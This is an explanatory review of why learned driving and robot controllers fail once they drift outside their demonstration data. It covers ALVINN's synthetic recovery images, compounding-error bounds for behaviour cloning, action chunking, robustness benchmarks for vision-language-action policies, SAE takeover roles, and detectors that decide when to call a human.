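# Recovering control when an AI system leaves the region its training covered

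## Basic terms: how a learned controller works and who can take over from it

A learned controller is a program that steers a car, flies a drone or moves a robot arm using a rule it learned from examples, usually recordings of a person doing the same job. It works well in situations that resemble the recordings but is unreliable in unfamiliar ones, which its own small mistakes can lead it into. Recovering control then depends on a person or a back-up system acting in time. Roboticists mostly treat this as a problem of training data, while human-factors researchers study how quickly and how well drivers can resume a task they had handed over.

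A car might learn lane keeping from ten hours of driving by a careful motorist who almost always stayed near the middle of the lane. On its first run alone, a slight steering error puts the car half a metre to the right. The camera picture now contains more verge and less road, and the lane line crosses it at an unfamiliar angle. No recording pairs that picture with the steering needed to correct the error. The program still outputs a steering angle, as it does for every picture, but its training did not determine what that angle should be, and the next error may well push the car further to the right.

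### From demonstrations to a policy

A system's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) writes the policy as π, a function from states to actions (or to probabilities of actions). A state is everything about the situation that matters for choosing an action. In the driving example, it is the car's position in the lane, its heading and speed, and the traffic around it. Cameras and other sensors capture only part of this, so a real policy uses observations in place of the state. A demonstration is a series of pairs (s\*, a\*), where s\* is a state the expert reached and a\* is the action the expert took there.

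Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get from demonstrations to a policy. Engineers treat the pairs as an ordinary supervised-learning problem and choose the policy that disagrees least with the expert:

π̂ = the π in Π that minimises the average of ℓ(π(s\*), a\*) over the recordings

Π is the set of rules the network can represent, and ℓ is a penalty for choosing a different action from the expert's. The average covers only states the expert visited. Nobody asks the expert during training what to do in states the learner reaches by itself.

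When an image classifier mislabels one photograph, the mistake doesn't change the next one, so its error rate on photographs held back from training is a fair estimate of its error rate in use. A controller's actions, however, change its later inputs. Steering slightly right changes what the camera records next, and a low error on held-back recordings is evidence only about the places where the expert drove. Covariate shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it acts for itself.

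Errors can also feed back more directly when a policy receives its own previous action as an input, as many do for smoother control. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so the network learns to rely on the previous action to predict the current one. If it then brakes by mistake, it is likely to keep braking. Other researchers had explained this latching as a confusion of cause and effect. Spencer and colleagues instead attribute it to which states the data contain. Every relevant variable was observable in the set-ups they examined, so unlimited data from every kind of state would have fixed the problem.

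Coverage is the set of situations represented well enough in the training data for the policy to have learned what to do in them. "Well enough" has no exact threshold, but it helps make this more precise to divide the share of time the learner spends in a state by the share the expert spent there. If the learner spends a tenth of its time near the verge and the expert spent a thousandth, the ratio is 100, so coverage is thin but the learner still has some examples to learn from. If the expert never went near the verge, the ratio is infinite, and reweighting the recordings cannot teach the learner what to do there.

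*Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes all physical interaction, not only driving, as this kind of closed loop. In its running example, a robot is sent to wash a cup, but its gripper closes without securing it. A failed attempt may damage the object or leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue its original plan.

### ALVINN and the missing mistakes

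Dean Pomerleau ran into the problem at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s while building ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The first version had some protection against it, more or less by accident. He trained the network on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes (Pomerleau 1989, *ALVINN*). The drawing program varied nearly 200 settings, including the van's position relative to the road centre, so the training set included off-centre views, each with a steering direction that the program could calculate. The van followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

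Drawing the scenes took about six hours of computing, though, and networks trained on gently curved artificial roads did badly on sharp real bends. Pomerleau wanted to train on live camera pictures while a person drove. He had already warned in the 1989 report that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, and that the network would also need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake, which a competent driver almost never provides.

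Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, explains why it was impractical to teach the network to recover by having the driver swerve on purpose. Someone would have to switch learning off while the van headed for the edge of the road and on again as it came back, or the network would learn to swerve as well as to recover. The driver would also have to repeat this in many settings, some of them in traffic.

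Pomerleau simulated the mistakes in software instead. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a program that shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, turning one real view into fifteen. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a more elaborate version that combined random shifts of up to 1.25 metres with rotations of up to six degrees. With these additions, the network could learn a road from about five minutes of human driving.

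Each invented view needed a steering answer too, and no person had given one. The program calculated it on the assumption that the driver was aiming at a point on the road a fixed distance ahead, and that a displaced van should aim at the same point. The radius of the arc that gets it there is

r = (l² + d²) / 2d

where l is the distance ahead and d is how far to the side of the point the van would end up if it drove straight on. Pomerleau set l to the distance covered in two to three seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, with the van one metre off line, the rule gives a radius of 594 metres; in published measurements human drivers had answered the same displacement with radii between 511 and 1,194 metres. So the recoveries ALVINN learned were a geometrical model's recoveries, and they were only as good as the model.

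Shifting a training image leaves an empty strip along one side, and the first method of filling it smeared the lane markings sideways. The length of the smear happened to correlate closely with the correct steering direction, so the network came to depend on it, even though real camera images contain no smear. A more realistic way of filling the strip cut the average steering error on 100 real test images from 3.5 to 2.2 output units (the network had 30 of these, running from sharp left to sharp right).

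Pomerleau also compared three networks on 100 metres of paved bicycle path. The first, trained only on live images, drove off the right-hand side. The second, which also trained on shifted and rotated views, completed the stretch, on average 28.9 centimetres right of centre with a standard deviation of 62.7. The third also kept 200 earlier training images so that recent ones could not crowd out the rest, and it averaged 2.7 centimetres off centre with a standard deviation of 14.8. The comparison is good evidence that varied training data helps, but weaker evidence that the altered views taught recovery. The training run had ended in a long right-hand bend, and Pomerleau attributes the first network's failure to a resulting bias towards turning right.

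### Who can take over

A person riding in Pomerleau's van could drive it like any other van. The usual terms for what such a person should do in a car come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard better known as J3016. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2 to 4 matter for handing over control. The table lists these levels alongside the people who help from a distance.

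| Person | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Level 2) | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and corrects the system unprompted |
| Fallback-ready user (Level 3) | Does all the driving, and asks for help when it cannot go on | May look away, but must respond to a request |
| Passenger (Level 4) | Does all the driving within set conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself | Nothing |
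| Remote assistant | Keeps driving | Supplies advice, permission or a new path |
| Remote driver | Carries out the person's commands | Steers and brakes over a communications link |
| Robot teleoperator | Carries out the person's commands | Moves the arm or the robot directly from a distance |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is the delicate one because the user no longer has to monitor the driving and only has to be receptive to a request to take over. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having watched for it. The system must therefore warn the user in good time, and it normally keeps driving for at least several seconds after its request. Some Level 3 systems can also stop by themselves where there is a clear hard shoulder, but they cannot guarantee this everywhere. Level 4 systems do guarantee it, and their designers may even prevent a passenger from taking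 the wheel during an emergency if they judge that this lowers the risk of a crash.

The levels describe features, so one car can have a Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 traffic-jam system and change level several times on a journey. They also describe expected roles, so a driver who ignores the road while a driver-assistance system is running still counts as the driver. A buyer or regulator can learn from a level number what the designers are relying on the person to do, but not whether people do it. People may not know what is expected of them, either. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found a gap between the clarity that J3016 offers and its users' understanding, though they add that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise.

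Remote help for a driverless car can take the form of remote assistance or remote driving. In one of SAE International's examples of remote assistance, a car stops for a large object in its lane. A person looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed, but the car does all the driving. The industry consortium AVSC (2023) likewise limits remote assistance to guidance and recommendations, without direct control of the vehicle. In remote driving, a person's hand movements have to reach the wheels over a network in real time. "Teleoperation" can refer to either, so SAE International avoids the word. In robotics it generally means direct control, and the teleoperator who rescues a robot arm is often the person who recorded its demonstrations.

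Regulators have begun to write these roles into law. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A proposal for the accompanying guidance covers a car that meets someone directing traffic by hand (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under the proposal, some systems could pass control to a fallback user, and manufacturers could also rely on remote intervention or let the person directing traffic drive the car.

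### Training coverage and declared conditions

The "set conditions" of Level 4 are formally called the operational design domain. These are the conditions under which the manufacturer has designed a system to function, such as road type, weather, speed, area and time of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that may run only inside a particular military base, by daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. The manufacturer declares this domain, but the training data determine coverage, whatever the manufacturer declares. Careful manufacturers try to make the two match, and new UN rules require manufacturers to support their safety case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, according to UN News (2026). Even so, a system can leave its operational design domain while still within its training coverage, or leave its coverage while still within the domain.

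The driving system ALVINN is a clear example of a controller leaving its training coverage but not its domain. Pomerleau trained a network on less than two miles of multi-lane highway with grass along the entire left side. In the camera image, the grass formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The triangle's size was a good guide to how far left the van was, and the network learned to steer largely by it. On the 32 test images where a guardrail replaced the grass, the average steering error was more than double that for the whole test set. ALVINN had no declared domain, but any sensible one ("multi-lane highway, daylight") would have included that guardrail. An earlier network had been trained on a dirt road with a ditch on its right. When the van drove the same road in the opposite direction, the ditch was on the left, and the van swerved from side to side.

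Pomerleau again created what the recordings lacked, this time by modelling the appearance of rare features and adding them to the training images. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1992) reports that after this change, a network trained on two miles of highway drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles an hour.

Conversely, a vehicle can leave its declared domain without leaving the region its training covered. Suppose the vehicle on the military base learned partly from recordings of the public road outside, which has the same surface, markings and width. If it drives out through the gate, it leaves its declared domain, but the conditions are not new to its policy. It should still stop, since the manufacturer has made no safety case for that road, but its steering will probably be fine until it does. Some departures are hard to classify. A highway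 system whose domain requires visible lane lines may cross a short stretch of worn lines by following a map or the car ahead, and SAE International does not necessarily count such a brief lapse as an exit from the domain.

This distinction matters when building an alarm. A map, a clock, a speedometer and a rain sensor can together detect most exits from a declared domain, because people define that domain by places, hours and weather. No specification would have mentioned a triangle of grass in the corner of the picture, so an alarm that checked only the declared conditions would have given no warning at the guardrail.

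### From detection to retraining

When the car drifts towards the verge, something first has to detect that the policy has left the region its training covered. A gate, meaning the rule or person that decides when control passes between machine and human, has to act on that detection. At Level 3, the system then sends the user a takeover request. The user needs some seconds to respond, and has to do so within the time budget, the interval before the system can no longer cope or the car hits something. At 50 miles an hour, the car travels about 22 metres each second. After taking the wheel, the user still has to stabilise a car that is off line and perhaps already turning. If nobody responds, the system has to fall back on a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop.

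The roles determine which of these steps occur. A Level 2 driver may get no takeover request and must then detect the problem as well as respond to it. A Level 4 car cannot rely on anyone inside it, so it goes straight to its own fallback and may request advice from a remote assistant once it has stopped. A robot arm at a workbench can often freeze for as long as its teleoperator needs, but a car in the fast lane cannot safely do the same.

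Retraining comes last, often days later and somewhere else. Every intervention, whether a driver turning the wheel or a teleoperator correcting a grasp, leaves a record of how a person acted in a situation the policy had reached. Training on these records is a form of interactive imitation learning. Driving records include real views of the road from a car that is out of position, along with the human steering that corrected it. Pomerleau had to create such examples artificially by shifting images.

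## How errors grow once a learned system drifts away from its demonstrations

When a car that learned to drive from recorded demonstrations steers half a metre off line, the consequences depend on its next few decisions. The mistake has almost no effect if they bring the car back, but if they take it further out, a low error rate on the recordings gives little assurance that the car will drive well. Researchers have developed a fair amount of theory about which outcome to expect, and some of their results seem contradictory until one compares the assumptions.

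### Two bounds on the cost of a mistake

Suppose a run lasts T decisions and every step costs something between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean being off the road. J(π) is the expected total cost with policy π in charge, and J(π\*) is the expert's. In states the expert visited, the policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability e. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell:

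J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²e

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake could happen. Until that mistake, the policy does exactly what the expert would have done, so it meets only states the expert visits, where its chance of a mistake averages e per step. The chance of at least one mistake over T steps is therefore at most Te. The other factor comes from the number of steps left after the first mistake, which is at most T. The recordings may contain nothing about the states that follow a mistake, so in the worst case the policy incurs the maximum loss of 1 on every remaining step.

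Ross and colleagues also point to problems in which the extra cost really does grow with the square of T, so nobody can tighten the bound without assuming more. In one of these, which Kääriäinen published in 2006, a program predicts a sequence one item at a time and uses the previous item as an input. During training that input is always correct, but in use it is the program's own last output. The expected number of mistakes over T steps is

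T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / 4e + 1/2

This formula describes a sequence of two-valued items in which one slip makes every later item wrong until a second slip makes them right again. With T = 100 and e = 0.001, it gives an expected total of about 4.7 mistakes. If mistakes did not affect later items, the expected total would be Te, or 0.1, while the upper bound, T²e, is 10. By the hundredth step, the chance of being wrong is about 9 per cent, although the error rate in training was 0.1 per cent. Over 1,000 steps, the expected total is 284 mistakes, about sixty times the total for 100 steps.

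We can get a better bound by measuring the error rate, e′, in the states the policy itself reaches. Consider a series of runs in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest, with t increasing from 0 (all expert) to T (all policy). The total gap between policy and expert is the sum of the T gaps between neighbouring runs.

Two neighbouring runs are easy to compare. They are identical up to step t − 1. At step t the policy acts in one and the expert in the other, and from then on the expert acts in both. If policy and expert choose the same action at step t, there is no gap. If they differ, the gap is whatever one wrong action costs when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Let u be the most that this can ever be. Each gap is then at most u times the chance of a disagreement at that step, and adding all T of them gives

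J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTe′

The size of the bound now depends on u. A minute of driving at ten decisions a second gives T = 600, and we can assume an error rate of 0.001. On a wide, empty road, an expert who takes over after a bad steering command might need five steps to straighten the car. With u at about 5, the bound on the extra cost is 3. On a mountain road with no barrier, one bad command near the edge may leave the car where even the expert can't recover it. Then u is close to 600 and the bound is 360, which is no better than T²e, even though the policy and its error rate are the same in both cases. According to Ross and colleagues, u stays constant as runs get longer if the expert gets back within a few steps to the kind of state it would have been in without the error.

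In this bound, u is defined with the expert acting at the very next step, so it is too small for a real system in which a person needs several seconds to take over. A low e also does not guarantee a low e′, because a policy may match the expert 999 times in 1,000 in the middle of the lane but almost never at the verge. To lower e′, somebody has to provide the right actions for states the policy has reached. DAgger and its successors in interactive imitation learning are designed to collect these corrections.

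### The car that brakes because it was braking

Latching, the habit of repeating the previous action, is the clearest case of e and e′ differing. It keeps a car braking after one mistaken touch of the brake. Training favours latching because repeating the last action is usually correct. Suppose a driver switches between braking and not braking once every five seconds, and the controller makes ten decisions a second. A policy that only repeats the last action is wrong only when the driver switches, so it agrees with the driver on 49 decisions out of 50. Despite its 2 per cent error rate, this policy would never begin to brake and, once braking, would never stop.

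Researchers noticed the pattern with steering in 2006 and with braking several times from 2017 onwards. In 2019 de Haan and colleagues named it causal misidentification. They described its telltale symptom as a policy doing worse with more information, such as a record of recent actions, when the mix of situations changed. In their account, the previous state and action influence both the current state and the expert's current choice, so the trained policy treats a correlation as a cause.

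Spencer and colleagues reply that when the data include both the previous state and action, a controlled experiment would find the same relation between state and action as the recordings show. They blame a shortage of data, or a class of policies too simple to contain the expert's rule. Either leaves some error, and training pushes that error into features that predict well on the recordings but go wrong when the policy's actions affect its later inputs.

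Spencer and colleagues concede that even unlimited data would not cure the problem if a cause were truly unobserved. This exception may matter more than it seems to, because human drivers brake for a siren or a pedestrian's glance, and many training sets record neither. Somebody who attributes the failure to causal confusion will want to remove the previous action from the inputs or test its influence by experiment. But policies often need that input for smooth control, and if Spencer and colleagues are right, the mix of states in the training data should change instead. The procedure that de Haan and colleagues proposed also needs an expert's help, though it may need less than DAgger does.

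### When the policy needs a live expert

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes, using the ratio of the time the policy spends in a state to the time the expert spends there. C is the largest value of that ratio over all states. Their example is a drone that learns to fly through a forest.

| Regime | Policy class contains the expert's rule | Expert visits every state the policy reaches | Extra cost of behaviour cloning | Live expert |
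|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero with enough data | Unnecessary |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, if only rarely | At most the smaller of TCue and T²e | Unnecessary if there is a good simulator |
| Hard | No | No | Up to T²e | Necessary |

In the middle regime, engineers can run the policy in a simulator, see which states it reaches, and give extra weight to the recordings that cover those states. The extra error then grows only in proportion to T, and the expert doesn't have to be consulted again. In the hard regime this fails because some states have no recordings to reweight.

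A finite C does not guarantee a bound much below T²e. For the minute of driving above, with u = 5 and C = 100, plain behaviour cloning has a bound of 300, against 360 from T²e. With C = 3, the bound is 9. A few stray recordings near the verge technically put a problem in the middle regime but change very little in practice. The regime depends on the data as well as the task, so it is partly a matter of choice. Pomerleau's shifted images, for example, added states that the driver had never visited.

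Spencer and colleagues also found that the standard benchmarks of the time all belonged to the easy regime, and that plain behaviour cloning solved them. Researchers had therefore learned little about drift from good scores on those benchmarks.

### When run length does not matter

The easy regime assumes unlimited demonstrations. With a limited number, some error remains even if the policy class contains the expert's rule. The usual analysis held that the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the run length, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that it need not grow with run length.

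Their version of behaviour cloning uses the logarithmic loss, which is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's recorded action. Adding these penalties over a run gives log(1/P) for the run as a whole, so training fits complete runs and not isolated decisions. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the policy's shortfall in reward is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

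8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, and R is the most reward a run can earn. Because T does not appear in the bound, the same number of demonstrations can be enough for short and long tasks. With a million candidate policies, a reward of 1 for finishing the task and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations keep the shortfall below 0.1, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

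The proof uses the fact that the expert's run and the policy's run are identical until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of the two is followed, so an estimate from the expert's recordings also applies to the policy's own runs. The older bound added T separate error rates to bound this chance. Foster and colleagues bound it directly for the whole run, which removes one factor of T. They remove the other by fixing R, so that a disaster early in a long run does no more damage than one in a short run.

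The result requires that the expert's rule be in the policy class and that the policy use the same network at every step, since a separate rule for each step would make log|Π| grow with T. If reward accrues at every step, R grows with T and so does the shortfall. If the expert also acts at random, the necessary number of demonstrations can again grow with the square of T. Foster and colleagues prove that, under the required conditions, no interactive method that consults a live expert can improve on this dependence on T for policy classes in general. They add that real problems may violate the assumptions, for instance when the network cannot represent the expert, as in both the Goldilocks and the hard regime.

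### When small errors grow exponentially

The argument about first disagreements only works if the policy matches the expert exactly most of the time. A policy can do that when choosing whether to brake, but a steering angle is a real number, and a network that outputs 3.0001 degrees where the expert chose 3 has already disagreed. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner gets within 1/n of the right function after n examples and still has an exact-match error of 100 per cent. With continuous actions, the policy leaves the expert's path slightly at the first step, and what matters is whether the gap grows.

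A learned policy's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T, even when the expert is smooth and predictable and the system is stable. Stable here means that the effect of any push shrinks by a constant factor at every step, both when the system is left alone and when the expert is in control. There are families of such problems in which every smooth policy does badly on at least one member. On that problem, the policy's error in use is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling set by how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 at T = 100 and about 17,000 at T = 200. Adding random noise to the policy's actions does not help if the noise has the same distribution in every state.

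The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. If we picture deviations as running either along a track or across it, the demonstrations contain movement only along the track, where both systems and both experts behave identically. A deviation across the track requires corrections of opposite sign in the two systems. No demonstration shows such a deviation, so no training method can determine which system produced the data.

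Both systems settle down when left alone, but a policy that does nothing would not imitate the expert's movements along the track. Copying those movements cancels an internal coupling that kept one of the systems stable. For one setting of the construction, a policy with correction strength a multiplies a deviation across the track by |1.5 + a| at each step in one system and by |a − 0.875| in the other. Setting a = −1.5 eliminates the deviation in the first system in one step but multiplies it by 2.375 at each step in the second. The best compromise makes both factors about 1.19, so a deviation of one millimetre grows to about three centimetres after 20 steps.

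The problem is worse if the system itself is unstable, like a broom balanced on a hand. In systems with enough dimensions, the error can double at every step, and no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs can prevent this, however complex its policy.

The two papers are compatible because they measure error differently. Foster and colleagues count exact disagreements, which can be rare if actions come from a short list, while Simchowitz and colleagues measure distances, which are never quite zero. Rounding steering angles into bins would make exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can compound. The exponential result also concerns the worst case in a constructed family of problems. When Foster and colleagues trained policies for a simulated two-legged walker, whose actions are continuous, how far the policies fell short did not depend on the length of the run.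 Simchowitz and colleagues also assume that the learner does not know the physics, but engineers with a good model of their vehicle can restrict themselves to policies that keep it stable.

One of their experiments matters to anybody who approves systems for use. On the hard construction, the error on held-back data fell throughout training, while the policy performed increasingly badly when run. Random actions did better than every trained policy because the system's own stability absorbed their effects.

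### What weakens the feedback

Most current robot policies already use a remedy for compounding error, action chunking, although their designers mostly adopted it for other reasons. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out several of them before observing again. In a stable system, deviations shrink on their own during the chunk, and the policy has fewer chances to react wrongly to its own mistakes. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks keep the error in use within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data, however long the run. The necessary length is usually short because it grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants. The guarantee requires the robot to carry out the chunk, so it doesn't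 cover a policy that predicts twenty actions but performs only one before predicting again.

The guarantee also requires that the system be stable without feedback from the policy. Robot arms often meet this condition because the policy only sets a target position for the hand, and a fast conventional controller moves the arm there. A system that needs constant balancing does not meet it, and Zhang and colleagues say that chunking is not a universal solution.

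Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested the explanations on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They confirmed that chunking reduces compounding error, but a policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did just as well, so neither the unbroken sequence nor the smaller number of decisions can be essential. Part of the reason is that people react late, so an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrators' actions better than the current one did. In other settings delay alone was not enough. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to the way a chunking policy learns to predict an action from several different delays, which works rather like averaging several models. Running the same policy with a randomly chosen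 delay at each step matched ordinary chunking in simulation and on real robots. These results are compatible with the stability argument, since acting on old observations also weakens the feedback between a policy and its latest error, but they suggest that the theory covers only part of what chunking does in practice.

A diffusion policy produces an action by refining random noise in steps, so the spread of its actions can change from state to state. This means it doesn't have to compromise between two opposite corrections. Suppose a deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step with an unknown sign, and the policy picks at random between the two corrections that might cancel it. Half the time the deviation vanishes, and otherwise it becomes 2.4 times as large. After ten steps the deviation survives in about one run in a thousand, but there it has grown to about 6,300 times its original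 size. Simchowitz and colleagues found this pattern of rare but large failures in their theoretical analysis. In their simulations, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and better still with chunking. A safety engineer may not welcome the trade, because rare large failures are the hardest to find in testing.

More varied demonstrations remove the cause of this error growth. In the two-system proof, the learner fails because the demonstrations never leave the track. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around it, the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to T. Zhang and colleagues create this spread by adding small random disturbances to the expert's commands as the machine carries them out. They record the commands the expert intended, so the data show how the expert recovers. This works even for systems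 that are unstable without the expert, provided the expert can stabilise them. Some runs must stay free of noise, because the disturbances push the average path off course and a policy trained only on disturbed runs reproduces that offset. On a simulated running robot, a single round of this data collection did about as well as methods that consult the expert repeatedly.

Pomerleau's shifted images served the same purpose, but the recoveries came from a formula. Disturbing the real commands produces the expert's own recoveries, but only from nearby states, so it won't teach a robot what to do when somebody moves the table.

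### How far current robot policies fall

Vision-language-action policies are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Most of them predict actions in chunks, and many use diffusion or a similar method. Their failures outside the training conditions therefore occur despite these remedies.

The best learned robot policies now succeed nearly every time on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed these tasks by moving the camera, starting the arm in a different pose, displacing or adding objects, and altering the lighting, among other changes. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released policies on both versions. They scored between 96.5 and 98.1 per cent on the original tasks, but averaged 58.3 per cent when the camera was changed and 60.4 per cent when the arm's starting pose was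 changed. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a steeper fall for a policy called w²VLA.

In *ForkCast*, Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) disturbed the task by moving the target object four centimetres during a simulated run, or by hiding it from the main camera behind a thin pillar. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) instead moved the base of a real robot arm.

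| Policy | Change | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Camera moved | 96.5 | 70.6 | Wang and colleagues |
| π0.5 | Objects displaced or added | 96.5 | 86.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| GR00T-N1.7 | Arm starts in a different pose | 97.9 | 38.4 | Wang and colleagues |
| FastWAM | Camera moved | 96.6 | 44.7 | Wang and colleagues |
| w²VLA | Camera moved | 88.6 | 9.8 | *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* |
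| w²VLA | Objects displaced or added | 88.6 | 67.3 | *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* |
| π0.5 | Object slips 4 cm during the run | 53.3 | 10.0 | Wen and colleagues |
| π0.5 | Object hidden from main camera | 53.3 | 16.7 | Wen and colleagues |
| π0.5 (real arm) | Base moved, same object | 95.0 | 33.3 | Kwon and colleagues |
| π0.5 (real arm) | Base moved, new object | 95.0 | 6.7 | Kwon and colleagues |

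How large a change looks to a person doesn't reliably predict how much it will hurt performance. On LIBERO, new lighting did not reduce π0.5's successes, but moving the camera reduced them by a quarter. Scores on familiar tasks don't predict the effect either. GR00T-N1.7 and π0.5 scored within two points of each other on those tasks, but when the arm started from a new pose, π0.5 still scored 75.1 per cent and GR00T-N1.7 scored lower. The last four rows use only 30 runs for each changed condition, though the drops are too large to be explained by chance.

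Most of these tests measure coverage rather than the growth of errors, because the robot is outside its training conditions from the first camera image. The changed starting pose comes closer to drift, since an earlier mistake would also leave the arm in an odd position. So does the slipping object, which also shows a drawback of chunking. The policy carried out 32 steps between predictions, and the object moved at step 40, so the arm continued for another 24 steps towards a place the object had left. *RobustVLA* (2025) describes compounding more directly. In its baseline policies, minor deviations in the executed motion, from motor calibration, jitter or delay, caused large failures later in the run. Task length also seems to matter. π0.5 scored 91.4 per cent on LIBERO's long tasks and about 98 per cent on the three other sets, though long tasks also have more parts that can go wrong.

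Kwon and colleagues offer the best evidence on how recoverable such failures are. After they moved the base, every failure on the pick-and-place task was a missed grasp. A person watched one failed attempt in each failing group and described in a sentence which way to move, roughly how much and when. The researchers turned the sentence into a brief push on the arm's motion and left the rest to the unchanged policy. Successes with the same object rose from 10 out of 30 to all 30. In the second bound, this means u was small, because the policy could finish the task once something brought the arm back to familiar states.

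The same push did not help with folding a shirt or stacking boxes, which failed in all 30 trials with and without it. When the researchers gave two policies instructions from outside their training set in simulation, only 22 to 23 per cent of the failing instructions led to errors of distance or force. In about half, the policy misread the instruction, such as by taking the bowl in the middle of the image when the instruction meant the middle bowl in a row on the table. Errors don't compound in a failure like that, because the arm moves smoothly to the wrong bowl and picks it up, much as it did in training.

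## Detecting the drift and deciding when to call for help

A detector can estimate how unfamiliar a situation is or how likely the task is to fail, and designers have to decide which estimate should bring in a person. A robot arm that reaches smoothly for the wrong bowl is failing even though its movements are familiar. A car that drifts towards the verge is in unfamiliar territory, but it may still get back by itself. One measurement may not reveal both problems.

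### Unfamiliar situations and likely failures

New lighting on the LIBERO tabletop tasks was unfamiliar to π0.5 but harmless, whereas new tasks are less clear-cut. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) report in *SAFE* that vision-language-action policies succeed 30 to 60 per cent of the time on tasks outside their training, compared with 80 to 90 per cent on familiar ones. An alarm that predicted failure on every new task would therefore be wrong in 30 to 60 per cent of those runs.

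The opposite case is a familiar situation with little room for error. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calls these situations bottlenecks and gives moving a spoon close to a person's mouth as one example. A feeding robot may have hundreds of recordings of that moment, but an error of a centimetre matters far more there than in mid-air.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

A common way to measure unfamiliarity is to train several copies of the policy, each on a different random sample of the demonstrations, and see how far their outputs differ. The copies produce nearly the same outputs where demonstrations are plentiful, but each extrapolates differently where there are none. In the middle of the lane, five copies might output steering angles of 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 degrees, a variance of 0.004. Near the edge of the road, they might output −6, 1, 4, 9 and 12 degrees,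 a variance of about 40. If an action has several components, Hoque and colleagues average the variance over them.

Agreement between copies of a model is weak evidence of safety, because they all learn from the same recordings. Five copies of ALVINN trained on the same stretch of highway would probably all have steered by the triangle of grass, and might also have agreed at the guardrail.

Disagreement can also mislead. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to get around a circular obstacle and has seen demonstrations in both directions. Where the two paths divide, some copies of the policy go left and others go right, so the variance is high even though every copy has a good plan and the training data covers that place well.

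Diff-DAgger avoids this by using the training error of a diffusion policy, which learns by adding random noise to recorded actions and predicting how to undo it. While the robot is running, the system adds noise many times to the action the policy has just produced and measures how accurately the network predicts how to undo it. The error is low if that action, in that situation, resembles the training data, so both routes round the obstacle pass this test. The system calls the expert if the error exceeds, say, the 99th percentile of its distribution over the training data several times in a row.

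Lee and colleagues compared this signal with a five-copy ensemble and with ThriftyDAgger's combination of signals. They trained policies to succeed about half the time on simulated tasks and ran each policy 100 times.

| Task | Diff-DAgger: failing runs flagged / false alarms in good runs (%) | Ensemble (%) | ThriftyDAgger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88 / 23 | 81 / 69 | 95 / 79 |
| Pushing, one expert | 83 / 8 | 100 / 89 | 100 / 98 |
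| Pushing, two experts | 100 / 48 | 29 / 10 | 58 / 34 |
| Plugging in a charger | 68 / 18 | 22 / 73 | 26 / 69 |

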